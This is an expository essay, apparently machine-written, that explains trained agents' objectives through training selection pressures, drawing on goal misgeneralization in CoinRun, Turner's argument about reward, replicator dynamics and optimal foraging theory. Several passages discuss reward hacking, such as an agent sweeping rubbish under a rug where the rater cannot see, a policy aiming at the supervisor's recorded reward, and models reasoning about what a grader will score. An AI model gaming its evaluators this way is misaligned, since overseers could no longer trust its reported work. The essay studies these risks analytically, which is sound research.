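# Explaining a Learned Agent's Objectives by the Selection Pressures of Its Training

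## Two ways to explain what a trained agent is after

Programmers create a modern AI agent by writing a procedure that adjusts a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing the behaviour line by line. The finished network often acts as though it had an objective. Researchers can explain this apparent objective by asking which behaviour the training favoured, or by looking inside the network for whatever produces the behaviour. Biologists have long explained animals in both ways, and much of the thinking about trained agents borrows from biology.

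A simple video game can separate the two explanations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained networks to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned points. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the round. After training, the agent ran right. Why did it run right?

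One explanation of why the agent runs right is that doing so earned reward during training. A character that stood still or wandered left earned none, so training strengthened whatever carried it right, past the obstacles. The other explanation describes the network as it is now. It takes in pixels, processes them through several layers of arithmetic, and outputs a high probability for the "right" button. A patient researcher might be able to trace the mechanism in those layers that produces this output.

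The two answers are compatible. Someone who knew every connection in the network could still ask why it has these connections and not others, and someone who knew the whole history of scores could still ask whether the network detects walls, tracks its own position, or just presses "right" unless something is in the way. The answers also suggest different interventions. Moving the coin during training may produce a different agent, while cutting some connections in the finished network may change how this agent moves without changing its history.

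### How training works

An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. It is written $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When training stops, the policy is frozen. The agent still responds to what is on the screen, but the rule it follows no longer changes.

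Reinforcement learning, the method used to train the coin agent, finds good weights by trial and error. The training environment here is a large supply of computer-generated levels. At each step, the policy receives an observation and picks an action. Occasionally the environment also produces a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The learning algorithm repeatedly goes through the recorded play and adjusts the weights, making actions more probable if they were followed by more reward than usual and less probable if they were followed by less. In the standard setup, the policy receives pixels but never the reward, which the learning algorithm uses to change the policy between stretches of play.

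Language models are first trained to predict the next word. The training program takes a stretch of existing text and has the network give a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, to every "token", which is a word or a piece of one). The penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next, so a $p$ of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a $p$ of one hundredth gives about 4.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the penalty, then repeats the process on more text. The text doesn't react to the network's predictions, so there is no environment like the one in the coin game, but a low penalty plays the same role as a high reward. Reinforcement learning often follows. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) bases its model of AI development on a network that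 first learns from a large body of data and then undergoes reinforcement learning, with a reward function that is itself learned from human feedback.

A selection pressure is any feature of training that makes it more likely to strengthen some behaviours than others. Reward is the obvious source, but the training environment matters as much. The designers of the coin levels rewarded the agent for collecting coins, and because of where they put the coins, they also rewarded it for running right, whether or not they meant to.

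### Mayr's warbler and Tinbergen's four questions

The standard statement of the distinction in biology is Ernst Mayr's *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961). Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire set off south on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes and called them equally legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Its species, unlike that of the screech owl nesting next to it, has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right cues. Its body becomes ready to fly once daylight drops below a certain number of hours. And a mass of cold air came through from the north that day.

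Mayr called the day length and the cold air, acting on the bird's physiology, proximate causes. The lack of winter food and the inherited constitution were ultimate causes, "causes that have a history", built into the bird over thousands of generations of selection. "Ultimate" here does not mean more important. Mayr thought a complete understanding needs both kinds, and he blamed many heated arguments on people answering different questions. In one example he quoted, earlier writers had explained a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that a meal of thyroid gland makes legs grow at any time, even in a tadpole far too young to leave the water. Loeb had identified what triggers the growth of legs without explaining why frogs have them.

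The frozen coin agent fits the scheme fairly well. The pixels now on the screen and the network's response to them are proximate causes of its next move. The coin's position in the training levels is an ultimate cause, because it is in the past and affects the agent now only through the weights that training produced. Mayr accepted that a bird acts purposefully, in the mechanical sense that a programmed computer does, but insisted that natural selection has no purpose. Training differs in that people choose the reward with a purpose in mind, and that purpose is separate from both kinds of cause. The designers meant the agent to pursue the coin, but when they later moved it, the agent mostly ran past it to the end of the level.

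Fifty years after Mayr's paper, *Cause and effect in biology revisited* described his account as still widely accepted, with good and bad results, and connected it to ongoing disputes, including one over how evolution and individual development affect each other. Development is the awkward case for trained networks too, which is easier to see with a finer scheme. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen set out four questions that a biologist can ask about any behaviour. According to Verhulst and Bolhuis (2010), three of them came from Huxley: causation, survival value and evolution. Tinbergen added ontogeny, the way the behaviour develops in an individual.

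| Tinbergen's question | Asked of the warbler | Asked of the coin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | What in the bird's body makes it take off tonight? | What computation turns these pixels into a press of "right"? |
| Ontogeny | How did this bird come to respond to day length as it grew up? | Through what series of weight changes did a random network come to run right? |
| Survival value | How does leaving in August help the bird survive and breed? | How did running right affect the reward? |
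| Evolution | From what ancestral habits does the migration descend? | Which earlier networks and training recipes did the designers build on? |

This is one mapping among several. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) puts the training data and the architecture in the development category. Its evolution category covers the incentives that shaped the dominant models in AI, and its function category covers a machine's purpose or consequences. This mapping works well for asking why the world contains so many machines of a certain type. It is less useful for the coin agent because it has no separate category for the fact that running right earned reward.

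The problem arises because training does two jobs that separate processes do in animals. Selection over many generations shapes the warbler's genes, and then the bird grows up. In a network, the updates that favour high-scoring behaviour also gradually build the one individual that has it. Training is the individual's development if we count the network as an individual from its random starting point onwards, but its evolutionary history if we count only the frozen policy. An explanation by selection pressure takes the second view. It cites what training favoured and leaves out the order of events, which is fine as long as the order made little difference. Tinbergen might not have minded the overlap. According to Taborsky (2014), biologists have relied on the four questions for five decades partly because they misunderstood Tinbergen's article, in which he offered the classification as a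 practical one and did not claim that the questions were logically separate.

### What training scores and what a policy aims at

Around 2019, writers on AI alignment, the study of whether AI systems pursue what their makers intend, made a similar distinction. Their slogan was that utility is not reward. Reward is the score that training assigns, and "utility" loosely means whatever the trained system aims at, if anything. Training optimises a policy, but the policy need not optimise anything itself, just as a bottle cap optimises nothing even though engineers have optimised it to keep bottles shut. Humans do have aims, but these differ from what selection would suggest. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet, as Langosco and colleagues point out, people tend to care more about proxies such as food or love than about how many descendants they have. If they cared about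 replication itself, sperm and egg donation would be far more popular.

For machines, the argument relies on the fact that a standard policy chooses each action without access to the reward. This shows that the reward need not be the policy's objective, so nobody can infer the objective from the reward alone. Some alignment writers went further and concluded that the reward function cannot be the objective, since nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. That seems too quick. People pursue things they will never observe, such as the welfare of their grandchildren's children, because they can represent them. A policy with enough knowledge of its own training could in principle represent the scoring process too, and Ngo and colleagues include "maximize the numerical reward recorded by the human supervisor" among the goals a policy might learn.

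"Objective" itself is ambiguous between something read from behaviour and something found inside. An as-if objective is a quantity whose maximisation describes the behaviour well, whatever goes on in the network. Langosco and colleagues, who speak of a "behavioral objective", make the idea precise by comparing two families of hypotheses about a recorded path $\tau$ through the game. In one family the policy is an agent that acts to gain some reward function $R$. In the other it is a mere device that executes a fixed rule $d$. Each family gets an average, weighted by how plausible its members $R$ or $d$ were beforehand, which is what $\eta$ stands for:

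$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

A common choice is to let $p(\tau \mid R)$ grow with $\exp(R(\tau))$, so that paths that collect more reward are exponentially more probable. If $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average, the behaviour counts as goal-directed, and Bayes' rule then indicates which $R$ fits it best. The calculation doesn't examine the network's internals, and its result depends on which reward functions and devices the observer included and how plausible they considered each one beforehand.

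A represented objective is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. Ngo and colleagues use a slightly more demanding definition, under which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest illustration is PlaNet, an agent with three learned components, which estimate the current state of the world, predict how an action will change it, and predict the reward. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, scores the results and uses the scores to refine its plan. If the reward component has learned to represent desirable outcomes robustly, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals under this definition.

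The coin agent has no such separate parts. It is a single network that maps pixels to actions, and Ngo and colleagues call it an important open question how far policies of that sort plan implicitly. So "get as far right as possible" can be a perfectly good as-if objective for the coin agent while its represented objective is the right-hand end of the level, or the wall, or nothing. If each of these produced the same play in the training levels, each would earn the same reward. (Philosophers disagree about how much of this machinery a system needs before it has a goal at all.)

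### A modest thesis and a strong one

The claim that training explains what an agent is after can mean two things. The modest version is that the selection pressures of training explain why a policy behaves as it does and let us make useful predictions about what it will do. The strong version adds that the training history and an as-if objective are enough, so we need not posit any objective represented inside the policy.

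One can accept the first claim and reject the second. Ngo and colleagues do something close to this. They expect internally represented goals to become much more extensive as AI develops, but they base their main heuristic for guessing which goals will appear on training. They say that, all else equal, policies are more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. The reverse combination is also possible. A policy might consist only of reflexes, with no represented objective, and it might still have been impossible to predict those reflexes from the reward.

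Different evidence counts against each thesis. Suppose a researcher finds activity inside the coin agent that represents a place in the level, and can send the agent somewhere else by altering that activity. This counts against the strong thesis for this agent, but not against the modest one, since the training history may well explain why the network represents that place. The modest thesis is weakened when a prediction drawn from the training fails, or when two policies trained under the same pressures later behave differently.

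Mayr would have accepted only half of even the modest thesis. He wrote that the theory of natural selection can describe and explain with considerable precision but cannot reliably predict, except in circular statements such as that fitter individuals will on average leave more offspring. His reasons included the randomness of mutation and the complexity of organisms, and he noted that parallel breeding lines under the same selection pressure respond at different rates and with different side effects. The equivalent circular statement about trained agents is that training produces policies that do well in training, so a prediction worth testing has to concern behaviour that the training did not score.

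Experimenters who train an agent know the reward exactly and can repeat the training from a new random start, which Mayr could not do with fossils. Langosco and colleagues did this and report that the behaviour was consistent across several starts. That is encouraging, but only for one kind of agent in one kind of game. In more mixed cases, the right model may be an experiment that Mayr used to illustrate unpredictability, in which two species of flour beetle competed in identical containers of flour until only one was left. At 29 °C and 70 per cent humidity, the same species won 55 times out of 66. Nobody could have predicted the winner of a single contest with certainty, but the odds were stable, and forecasts about training runs may often have to be stated as odds too.

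## How training selects behaviour

We can state exactly what it means for training to favour one behaviour over another by looking at how a single update changes the policy's weights.

### A single update

Imagine a game with one decision. The low road pays 1 point and the high road pays 2, and an untrained policy happens to take the low road nine times in ten. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, lets the policy pick a road $a$, collects the reward $R$, and changes the weights by

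$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the step size. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$ gives, for each weight, how much a slight increase in that weight would raise the log-probability of the road just taken. Moving the weights in this direction makes the same choice more likely next time. A reward of 2 moves them twice as far as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged.

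So each trip along the low road makes the low road more likely too, since 1 point is still a positive reward. The high road can gain only because its updates are larger and the two probabilities must add up to one. Most algorithms subtract the usual reward first, so that a worse-than-usual choice becomes less likely straight away. This makes training less noisy but doesn't change where it heads on average, because the log-probability term averages to zero:

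$$E[\nabla \log \pi] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(a)}{\pi(a)} = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Any change that makes one action more probable makes the others less probable by the same total amount. The gradients of the actions' log-probabilities therefore average to zero when each is weighted by its action's probability.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. One of the averages here is zero, so

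$$E[R\,\nabla \log \pi] = \mathrm{Cov}(R, \nabla \log \pi)$$

A weight grows if the actions it makes more likely tend to bring above-average reward. If a policy gets the same reward whatever it does, say 10 points, its weights don't change on average, however large that reward is.

The same formula applies to a whole round of a game, using the sum of the log-probabilities of all the actions. If the coin agent makes a pointless hop on its way to the coin, the update for that round strengthens the hop as well. Over many rounds, pointless hops are about as common in bad rounds as in good ones, so their covariance with reward is close to zero. Finite training can leave some of this noise in the policy, which is one reason two runs of the same training can produce different policies.

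### The same covariance in biology

Biologists describe natural selection with a covariance of the same form. George Price published the general equation in 1970, and according to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), Robertson had found the covariance formula independently in 1966 while working on dairy farming. The derivation takes a few lines, which Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, sets out. Suppose that type $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of a population and has trait value $z_i$. Its relative fitness $w_i$ is the factor by which its share changes, so $q_i' = w_i q_i$, and the average of $w$ is 1. The mean trait then changes by

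$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i (q_i' - q_i)\,z_i + \sum_i q_i'\,\Delta z_i = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + E(w\,\Delta z)$$

If the trait is the date a warbler leaves New Hampshire, the covariance measures how far the average date shifts because birds that depart on some dates have more offspring than birds that depart on others. The last term covers any change in date between parents and offspring. If offspring inherit their parents' dates exactly, only the covariance is left.

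When the equation is applied to the policy instead of the birds, the population is all the actions the policy might take, weighted by their probabilities. Reward takes the place of fitness, and the trait is $\nabla \log \pi$. The match is imperfect because relative fitness is a ratio to the average and reward isn't, and because a direction in which weights could move is an odd sort of trait. Frank describes the Price equation as a notation for change that assumes nothing about how the values change, so it holds for any changing population. The fact that training can be written in this form is therefore no evidence that it resembles evolution in any richer way. The equation also covers only one step. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) notes that the equation's most abstract form doesn't contain enough information to follow several rounds of selection. The policy gradient has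 the same limitation, because the policy acts differently after each update and the covariance must be recalculated.

### The replicator equation

A simpler trait gives a more useful result. Let $z$ be 1 if the action is $a$ and 0 if it is anything else, a device that *The Price equation program* (2018) applies to types of individual. The covariance of reward with $z$ is $\pi(a)r(a) - \pi(a)\bar r$, where $r(a)$ is the average reward for action $a$ and $\bar r = \sum_b \pi(b) r(b)$ is the average over all actions. If the probability of $a$ changes continuously at this rate, we have the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory:

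$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt} = \pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - \bar r\bigr)$$

In a population, $\pi(a)$ is the share of individuals that play $a$, and for a single learner it is the probability of choosing $a$. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this correspondence the "population-policy equivalence". In both cases, the growth of $\pi(a)$ depends on its current value and on how much better than average $a$ performs.

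Some learning rules follow this equation exactly on average. The economist John Cross proposed one in 1973, for rewards between 0 and 1. After action $a$ earns reward $r$, its probability rises by $\alpha r(1 - \pi(a))$, and every other action loses the fraction $\alpha r$ of its own probability. On average, $a$ gains $\alpha\pi(a)r(a)(1-\pi(a))$ from the times the learner chooses it and loses $\alpha\pi(a)\sum_{b \neq a}\pi(b)r(b)$ from the times it chooses something else. The net change is $\alpha\pi(a)(r(a) - \bar r)$, which is the replicator equation. Any single learner deviates from this average, but the deviations shrink as the steps get smaller. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) studied a version of an older psychological theory of this kind, due to Bush and Mosteller, and gave conditions under which it becomes the replicator process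 in the continuous-time limit. When those conditions fail, the learner's behaviour also reflects probability matching, the tendency to choose options in proportion to how often they are rewarded instead of settling on the best one.

The other exact case is closer to modern practice. Networks usually produce a score $y_a$, called a logit, for each action, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $\pi(a) = e^{y_a}/\sum_b e^{y_b}$. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, whereas a plain gradient uses how far the adjustable numbers move. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the logits are the adjustable numbers, the natural gradient raises each action's logit at a rate equal to that action's reward, which yields the replicator equation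 exactly.

The plain gradient raises each logit at the rate $\pi(a)(r(a) - \bar r)$, with an extra factor of $\pi(a)$. In terms of probabilities, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write the result as

$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt} = \pi(a)\Bigl(\pi(a)A(a) - \sum_b \pi(b)^2 A(b)\Bigr), \qquad A(a) = r(a) - \bar r$$

In the game with two roads, the average reward is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$. The high road's reward is 0.9 above this average, and the low road's is 0.1 below it. Under the replicator equation, the high road's probability grows at a rate of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Under the plain softmax gradient, it grows at a rate of $0.1 \times (0.09 + 0.081 - 0.009) = 0.0162$, less than a fifth as fast.

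The gap widens as the better action gets rarer. With two actions whose rewards differ by 1, the speed is $p(1-p)$ under the replicator equation and $2p^2(1-p)^2$ under the plain gradient, where $p$ is the probability of the better action. Solving both equations for the time it takes the high road to reach a probability of 0.9 gives the following, in the equations' own units of time:

| Starting probability of the high road | Time under the replicator equation | Time under the plain softmax gradient |
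|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 61 |
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 513 |

Hennes and colleagues built a small test in which this slowness matters. Their learner plays matching pennies, where it wins by showing the same side of the coin as its opponent. The opponent shows heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner also has a third option that always forfeits. By the time tails becomes the right choice, the plain softmax learner has almost stopped playing it and takes a long time to return to it. Its shortfall against the best fixed choice grows in proportion to the length of the game, whereas Hedge, an algorithm equivalent to a step-by-step version of the replicator equation, keeps the shortfall constant. The policy that training produces can therefore depend on the order of the rewards and on the learning rule, so an explanation that cites only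 what was rewarded is incomplete.

The learning rule also matters when two behaviours both earn the highest available reward. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between their probabilities never changes. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the plain gradient, the behaviour that was more probable at the start increases its lead. Since both behaviours earn the same reward, the explanation for which one the agent favours has to come from the starting policy and from the inductive bias of the network and its learning rule.

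### What the policy never tries

If $\pi(a) = 0$, the right-hand side of the replicator equation is zero however large $r(a)$ is. For the step-by-step form of the natural gradient, *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the policy after any number of steps as the starting probability of each action, multiplied by an exponential of its accumulated estimated value and then rescaled. An action that starts with probability zero therefore stays at zero, whatever its estimated value.

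A softmax policy gives every action a nonzero probability, but an action can be so unlikely that it probably never occurs in training. If an action has a one-in-a-billion chance at each decision and training lasts for a million decisions, the chance that it ever occurs is about one in a thousand. REINFORCE calculates its updates from what occurred, so even a reward of a million points for that action would almost certainly change nothing.

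The probability of an untried action can still change, falling when training strengthens the alternatives and rising when training weakens them. In a neural network, where all behaviour shares the same weights, practice at jumping over rocks may also make the agent more likely to jump when it first meets a pit. But an action's own consequences can't make it more likely until the agent has tried it.

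Barzdukas and colleagues showed how training can select among behaviours a language model already has. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on 1,500 transcripts in which one of two characters answers multiple-choice questions. Alice answers correctly if the question is labelled A and refuses if it is labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. Apart from the labels, the questions were identical. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time. They then ran reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, and rewarded only correct answers. Afterwards, the model answered as Alice essentially every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A-labelled questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B-labelled ones.

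No reward depended on a B-labelled question. Refusals on B-labelled questions still became more common, because they were part of the Alice character, and Alice did well on A-labelled questions. Training on B-labelled questions instead produced the Bob character, who refused A-labelled ones. The researchers put both characters in by hand and don't claim that natural failures look like this. The experiment shows that reward can strengthen a behaviour that was never itself rewarded, if the network links it to one that was.

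### Skinner's selection by consequences

The comparison between learning and evolution comes from psychology, and its best-known statement is *Selection by Consequences* (1981), by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Skinner argued that one kind of causation works at three levels: natural selection shapes species, reinforcement shapes what an individual does during its life, and a similar process shapes the practices of cultures. At the individual level, the consequences of an action make an animal do it more or less often. Skinner allowed that this kind of causation could also operate in machines made by living things.

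For Skinner this removed the need to explain behaviour by purposes. On his account, a rat presses a lever because food followed earlier presses, not for the sake of the food to come. Börgers and Sarin's result gives some mathematical support for comparing learning with evolution, but none for dismissing purposes, because the replicator equation describes only how often a behaviour occurs, not what produces it. Reinforcement might strengthen a reflex in the rat, or a habit of picturing food and working out how to reach it.

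### How gradient training differs from natural selection

Evolution works on a population of organisms that carry different genes, while gradient training usually works on one network with one value for each weight. The actions that this network might take compete, rather than different organisms. Frank connects the two cases by imagining a population whose members become more and more alike. The statistical association between trait and fitness then becomes an ordinary slope, and another measure of distance replaces the covariance matrix, which records how much variation there is in each direction. The matrix comes from the variation in a natural population, but an algorithm's designer chooses the measure. A gradient method can change a weight that has only one value, whereas selection cannot change a trait that does not vary in the population.

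The changes are also directed. A policy-gradient algorithm computes which way to move each weight and changes all the weights together, whereas mutations occur regardless of whether they would help, and selection then keeps some of them. But the algorithm uses only the results of the actions it sampled, so in the game above, the high road's 2 points can't affect the weights until the policy takes the high road.

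Feedback in training is often much denser than in natural selection. A warbler's whole life of decisions yields one result, the number of its surviving young, while a language model learning to predict text receives a penalty at every word. Feedback in reinforcement learning can be as sparse as in nature, as with the coin agent, which got points only at the end of a round. Text prediction also supplies the right answer. With the penalty $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the correct word, training pushes up that word's logit at a rate of $1 - p$, which is greatest when $p$ is near zero. Under a plain policy gradient, the average push on an action's logit is $\pi(a)(r(a) - \bar r)$, where $\pi(a)$ is the action's probability, $r(a)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. This push shrinks to zero as the action becomes rare. So the rule that an untried action is never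 selected holds for learning by trial and error but not for learning to predict. A language model can pick up from text a behaviour it would never have tried on its own, and reinforcement learning can then select it.

### Is reward the target?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He doesn't expect training to produce such agents in general, because reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and need not make it interested in reward.

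His main example is an agent that people train by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led up to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the agent later works out that the button causes these updates, it will know that pressing the button itself would make it more likely to press it again. But it would need a reason to want that, and training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish, not about the button.

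Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that seek it. If selection for something always produced agents that seek it, evolution would have made people seek genetic fitness, and it didn't. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever always accompanies it, as running right did in the coin game. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the reward-maximising policy, but in his view they don't show that training produces reward-seekers, because they depend on the agent trying everything. His example is a highly rewarding drug on the other side of the world, which doesn't eventually draw everybody to it because people who never try it never have the habit reinforced.

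A parallel claim about fitness predates the debate over AI. *Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness that biologists have used and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. It maintains that the basic theory of evolution can therefore be stated without mentioning fitness. A biologist can say which birds left more young, and why, without supposing that anything was aiming at high fitness. Likewise, in the replicator equation, $r(a) - \bar r$ is the proportional growth rate of an action's probability, and nothing in the policy has to use it.

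"A measure of strength and not a target" accurately describes reward in a single REINFORCE update, where reward only multiplies the step. Doubling every reward would have the same effect as doubling the learning rate $\alpha$. The phrase is misleading for the average of many updates, because the differences between rewards also determine the direction of that average. The expected update is the gradient of expected reward, since $\nabla \sum_a \pi(a) r(a) = \sum_a \pi(a) r(a) \nabla \log \pi(a)$. Reward is therefore a target of the training algorithm in this sense, and Turner's argument is best read as a claim about the trained policy.

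The evolutionary half of the argument is weaker than it looks, because genes build animals that then learn most of what they want. *Two notions of a goal* points out that people start life with very few target states, such as suckling, and acquire the rest from feedback. Human indifference to genetic fitness is therefore the result of evolution followed by learning, whereas reinforcement learning acts directly on the policy whose aims are in question. Learning within a lifetime is the closer comparison, and the evidence there is mixed. Turner accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, though he thinks it is rarely their main motive.

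The argument is also limited in scope. Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the policy maps observations directly to actions without a learned model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This is clearly right for some designs, such as PlaNet, the planning agent described earlier, which optimises predicted reward while it acts.

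Even a model-free policy could come to pursue reward if it were able to represent it. Turner gives the example of someone who eats a slice of pizza while thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding". The pizza is good, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to eating it, including the one about reward. After enough repetitions, the person chooses things because they expect them to be rewarding. This requires that thoughts about reward already occur and influence action, just as the high road must have some probability before training can favour it.

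Once an agent has several tendencies, the training cases determine which ones selection favours. Suppose a tidying agent has two tendencies, one to put rubbish away and one to do whatever it expects to score well. When both lead to the same action, reward cannot favour either. But if the person giving the reward can't see under the rug, sweeping rubbish under it scores as well as using the bin and takes less time. An agent that pursues the score will find such shortcuts more often than one that cares where the rubbish goes, and where a shortcut earns more reward, selection favours the tendency to pursue the score.

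Turner expects an agent to learn to care about rubbish before it understands where its reward comes from. Once it understood this, it would have a reason not to press the button, because pressing it would turn the agent into one that no longer put rubbish away. This is plausible for a robot that begins with no knowledge. But a language model has usually been trained on a good deal of text about rewards and training before reinforcement learning starts, so it may be able to reason about its reward from the first update. Turner writes that he had not yet tried to analyse that case. Barzdukas and colleagues cite recent reports of models reasoning about which behaviour a likely grader would score best.

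## How behavioural ecologists infer what an animal maximises

Behavioural ecologists study behaviour as a product of natural selection. They cannot look up an animal's reward as they could a trained agent's, so they guess what selection favoured, calculate what an animal would do if the guess were right, and watch the animal to test the prediction. They have used this method since the 1960s, mostly to study foraging, because food, time and energy are easier to measure than surviving offspring.

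### The parts of an optimality model

An optimality model has three parts. The strategy set lists what the animal could do. The currency is the quantity that the model assumes the animal maximises. The constraints are the facts that determine how much each strategy yields, such as how fast the animal flies. *Foraging Theory* (Stephens, 1988) describes the basic model of diet choice in these terms. A predator meets several types of prey, and a strategy gives the probability that it attacks each type. The currency is the long-term average rate of net energy intake. One constraint is that the predator can't search for prey and handle it at the same time.

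Selection favours animals that leave descendants, but no one can count how many descendants a warbler gains by eating a particular caterpillar, so behavioural ecologists use energy as a stand-in. In *Optimal foraging*, a 1977 review, Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov found that a decade of models shared the assumption that fitness depends on how efficiently an animal forages, measured in some currency, and that natural selection has produced animals that forage so as to maximise it. The currency is an as-if objective, because the model doesn't require the predator to know anything about energy.

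To use such a model, a researcher chooses a decision to study, writes down the three parts, measures the constraints and calculates which strategy brings in the most currency. The researcher then compares this strategy with what the animals do. If the two differ, at least one part of the model is wrong, and the researcher needs new observations to test a revised model.

Foraging researchers must propose a currency, the quantity an animal is supposed to maximise, before they look at the data. They choose it by reasoning about what would help the animal survive and breed. Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) contrast foraging models with the descriptive models common in psychology and economics, where researchers use the observed choices to work out what the chooser values. If foraging researchers chose the currency to fit the observed behaviour, they would always find one, because any behaviour maximises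 some quantity, such as a score that gives one point for whatever the animal did and none for anything else.

### When to leave a patch

Many animals find food in patches. A bird searches one tree, finds less and less as it goes on, and at some point flies to the next. It spends most of its day flying if it leaves each tree too soon, or searching trees it has already emptied if it leaves too late. In 1976 Eric Charnov published the best-known solution to the problem of when to leave, the marginal value theorem.

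Suppose that all patches are alike and that travel between them takes time $D$. Let $G(T)$ be the net energy an animal has gained after spending time $T$ in a patch. The strategy set is every possible $T$, and the currency is the average rate of gain over the whole cycle of travelling and feeding:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{G(T)}{D+T}$$

Differentiating this gives

$$\frac{d\rho}{dT} = \frac{G'(T) - \rho(T)}{D+T}$$

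where $G'(T)$ is the rate at which the animal is gaining energy at that moment. While $G'(T)$ is above the average $\rho(T)$, staying longer raises the average. Once it is below, staying longer lowers the average. So the animal should leave when its current rate of gain has fallen to the average rate for the environment, travel included.

For a worked example, take a patch that yields 1 unit of food per step at first and about 1 per cent less with each step after that. (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained artificial foragers on patches with this rate of decay.) After $T$ steps the current yield is $e^{-0.01T}$ and the total gain is $100(1-e^{-0.01T})$. Setting the current yield equal to the average gives

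$$e^{-0.01T} = \frac{100\,(1-e^{-0.01T})}{D+T} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e^{0.01T} = 1 + 0.01\,(T+D)$$

If travel takes 50 steps, the forager should stay about 86 steps, leaving when the yield has dropped to 0.42 units per step and it has taken 58 per cent of the food. If travel takes 100 steps, it should stay about 115 steps, leaving at 0.32 units per step with 68 per cent of the food. The starting yield cancels out of the equation, so it does not affect the best stay, as *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* notes for patches of the same shape. If every patch in the habitat were twice as rich, the forager would gain twice as much but should stay just as long.

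The theorem says nothing directly about how much a mistake costs, but the example can supply that too. These are the average gains for a forager whose travel takes 50 steps:

| Steps spent in each patch | Average gain per step | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.376 | 89% |
| 60 | 0.410 | 97% |
| 86 | 0.424 | 100% |
| 120 | 0.411 | 97% |
| 129 | 0.405 | 96% |
| 172 | 0.370 | 87% |

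The peak is very flat. A forager can be off by a third in either direction and lose only about 3 per cent, so selection is weak close to the optimum. The curve is also lopsided. A forager that leaves 43 steps early loses more than twice as much as one that leaves 43 steps late, so an animal that can't judge the moment exactly does better to err on the late side.

If patches differ, the same condition applies to each, with $\rho$ now averaged over the whole habitat. Suppose travel takes 50 steps, half the patches initially yield 1 unit per step, and half initially yield 2. The best forager then averages about 0.67 units per step and leaves any patch when its yield drops to that level, which takes 41 steps in a poor patch and 110 in a rich one. The poor patches are the same as in the first example, where the best stay was 86 steps, but the forager now leaves them sooner because the alternatives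 are better. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013) prove in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* that, in general, improving one type of patch shortens the best stay in every other type.

Calcagno and colleagues also found that researchers often attribute to the theorem predictions it doesn't make. A common one is that animals should stay longer when patches are richer. The theorem predicts this for rich and poor patches within the mixed habitat above, but not for a habitat of rich patches compared with a habitat of poor ones. An experimenter who confuses the two comparisons could reject the theorem because of a result it predicts.

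### Great tits and sawdust

Richard Cowie tested the marginal value theorem in 1977 on great tits in an aviary. He hid mealworms in yogurt cups filled with sawdust, so a bird had to dig for them and found fewer the longer it dug (Stephens 2008). Each cup, or patch, started with the same amount of food. Cowie varied the travel time between patches, partly by using lids that were easy or hard to remove.

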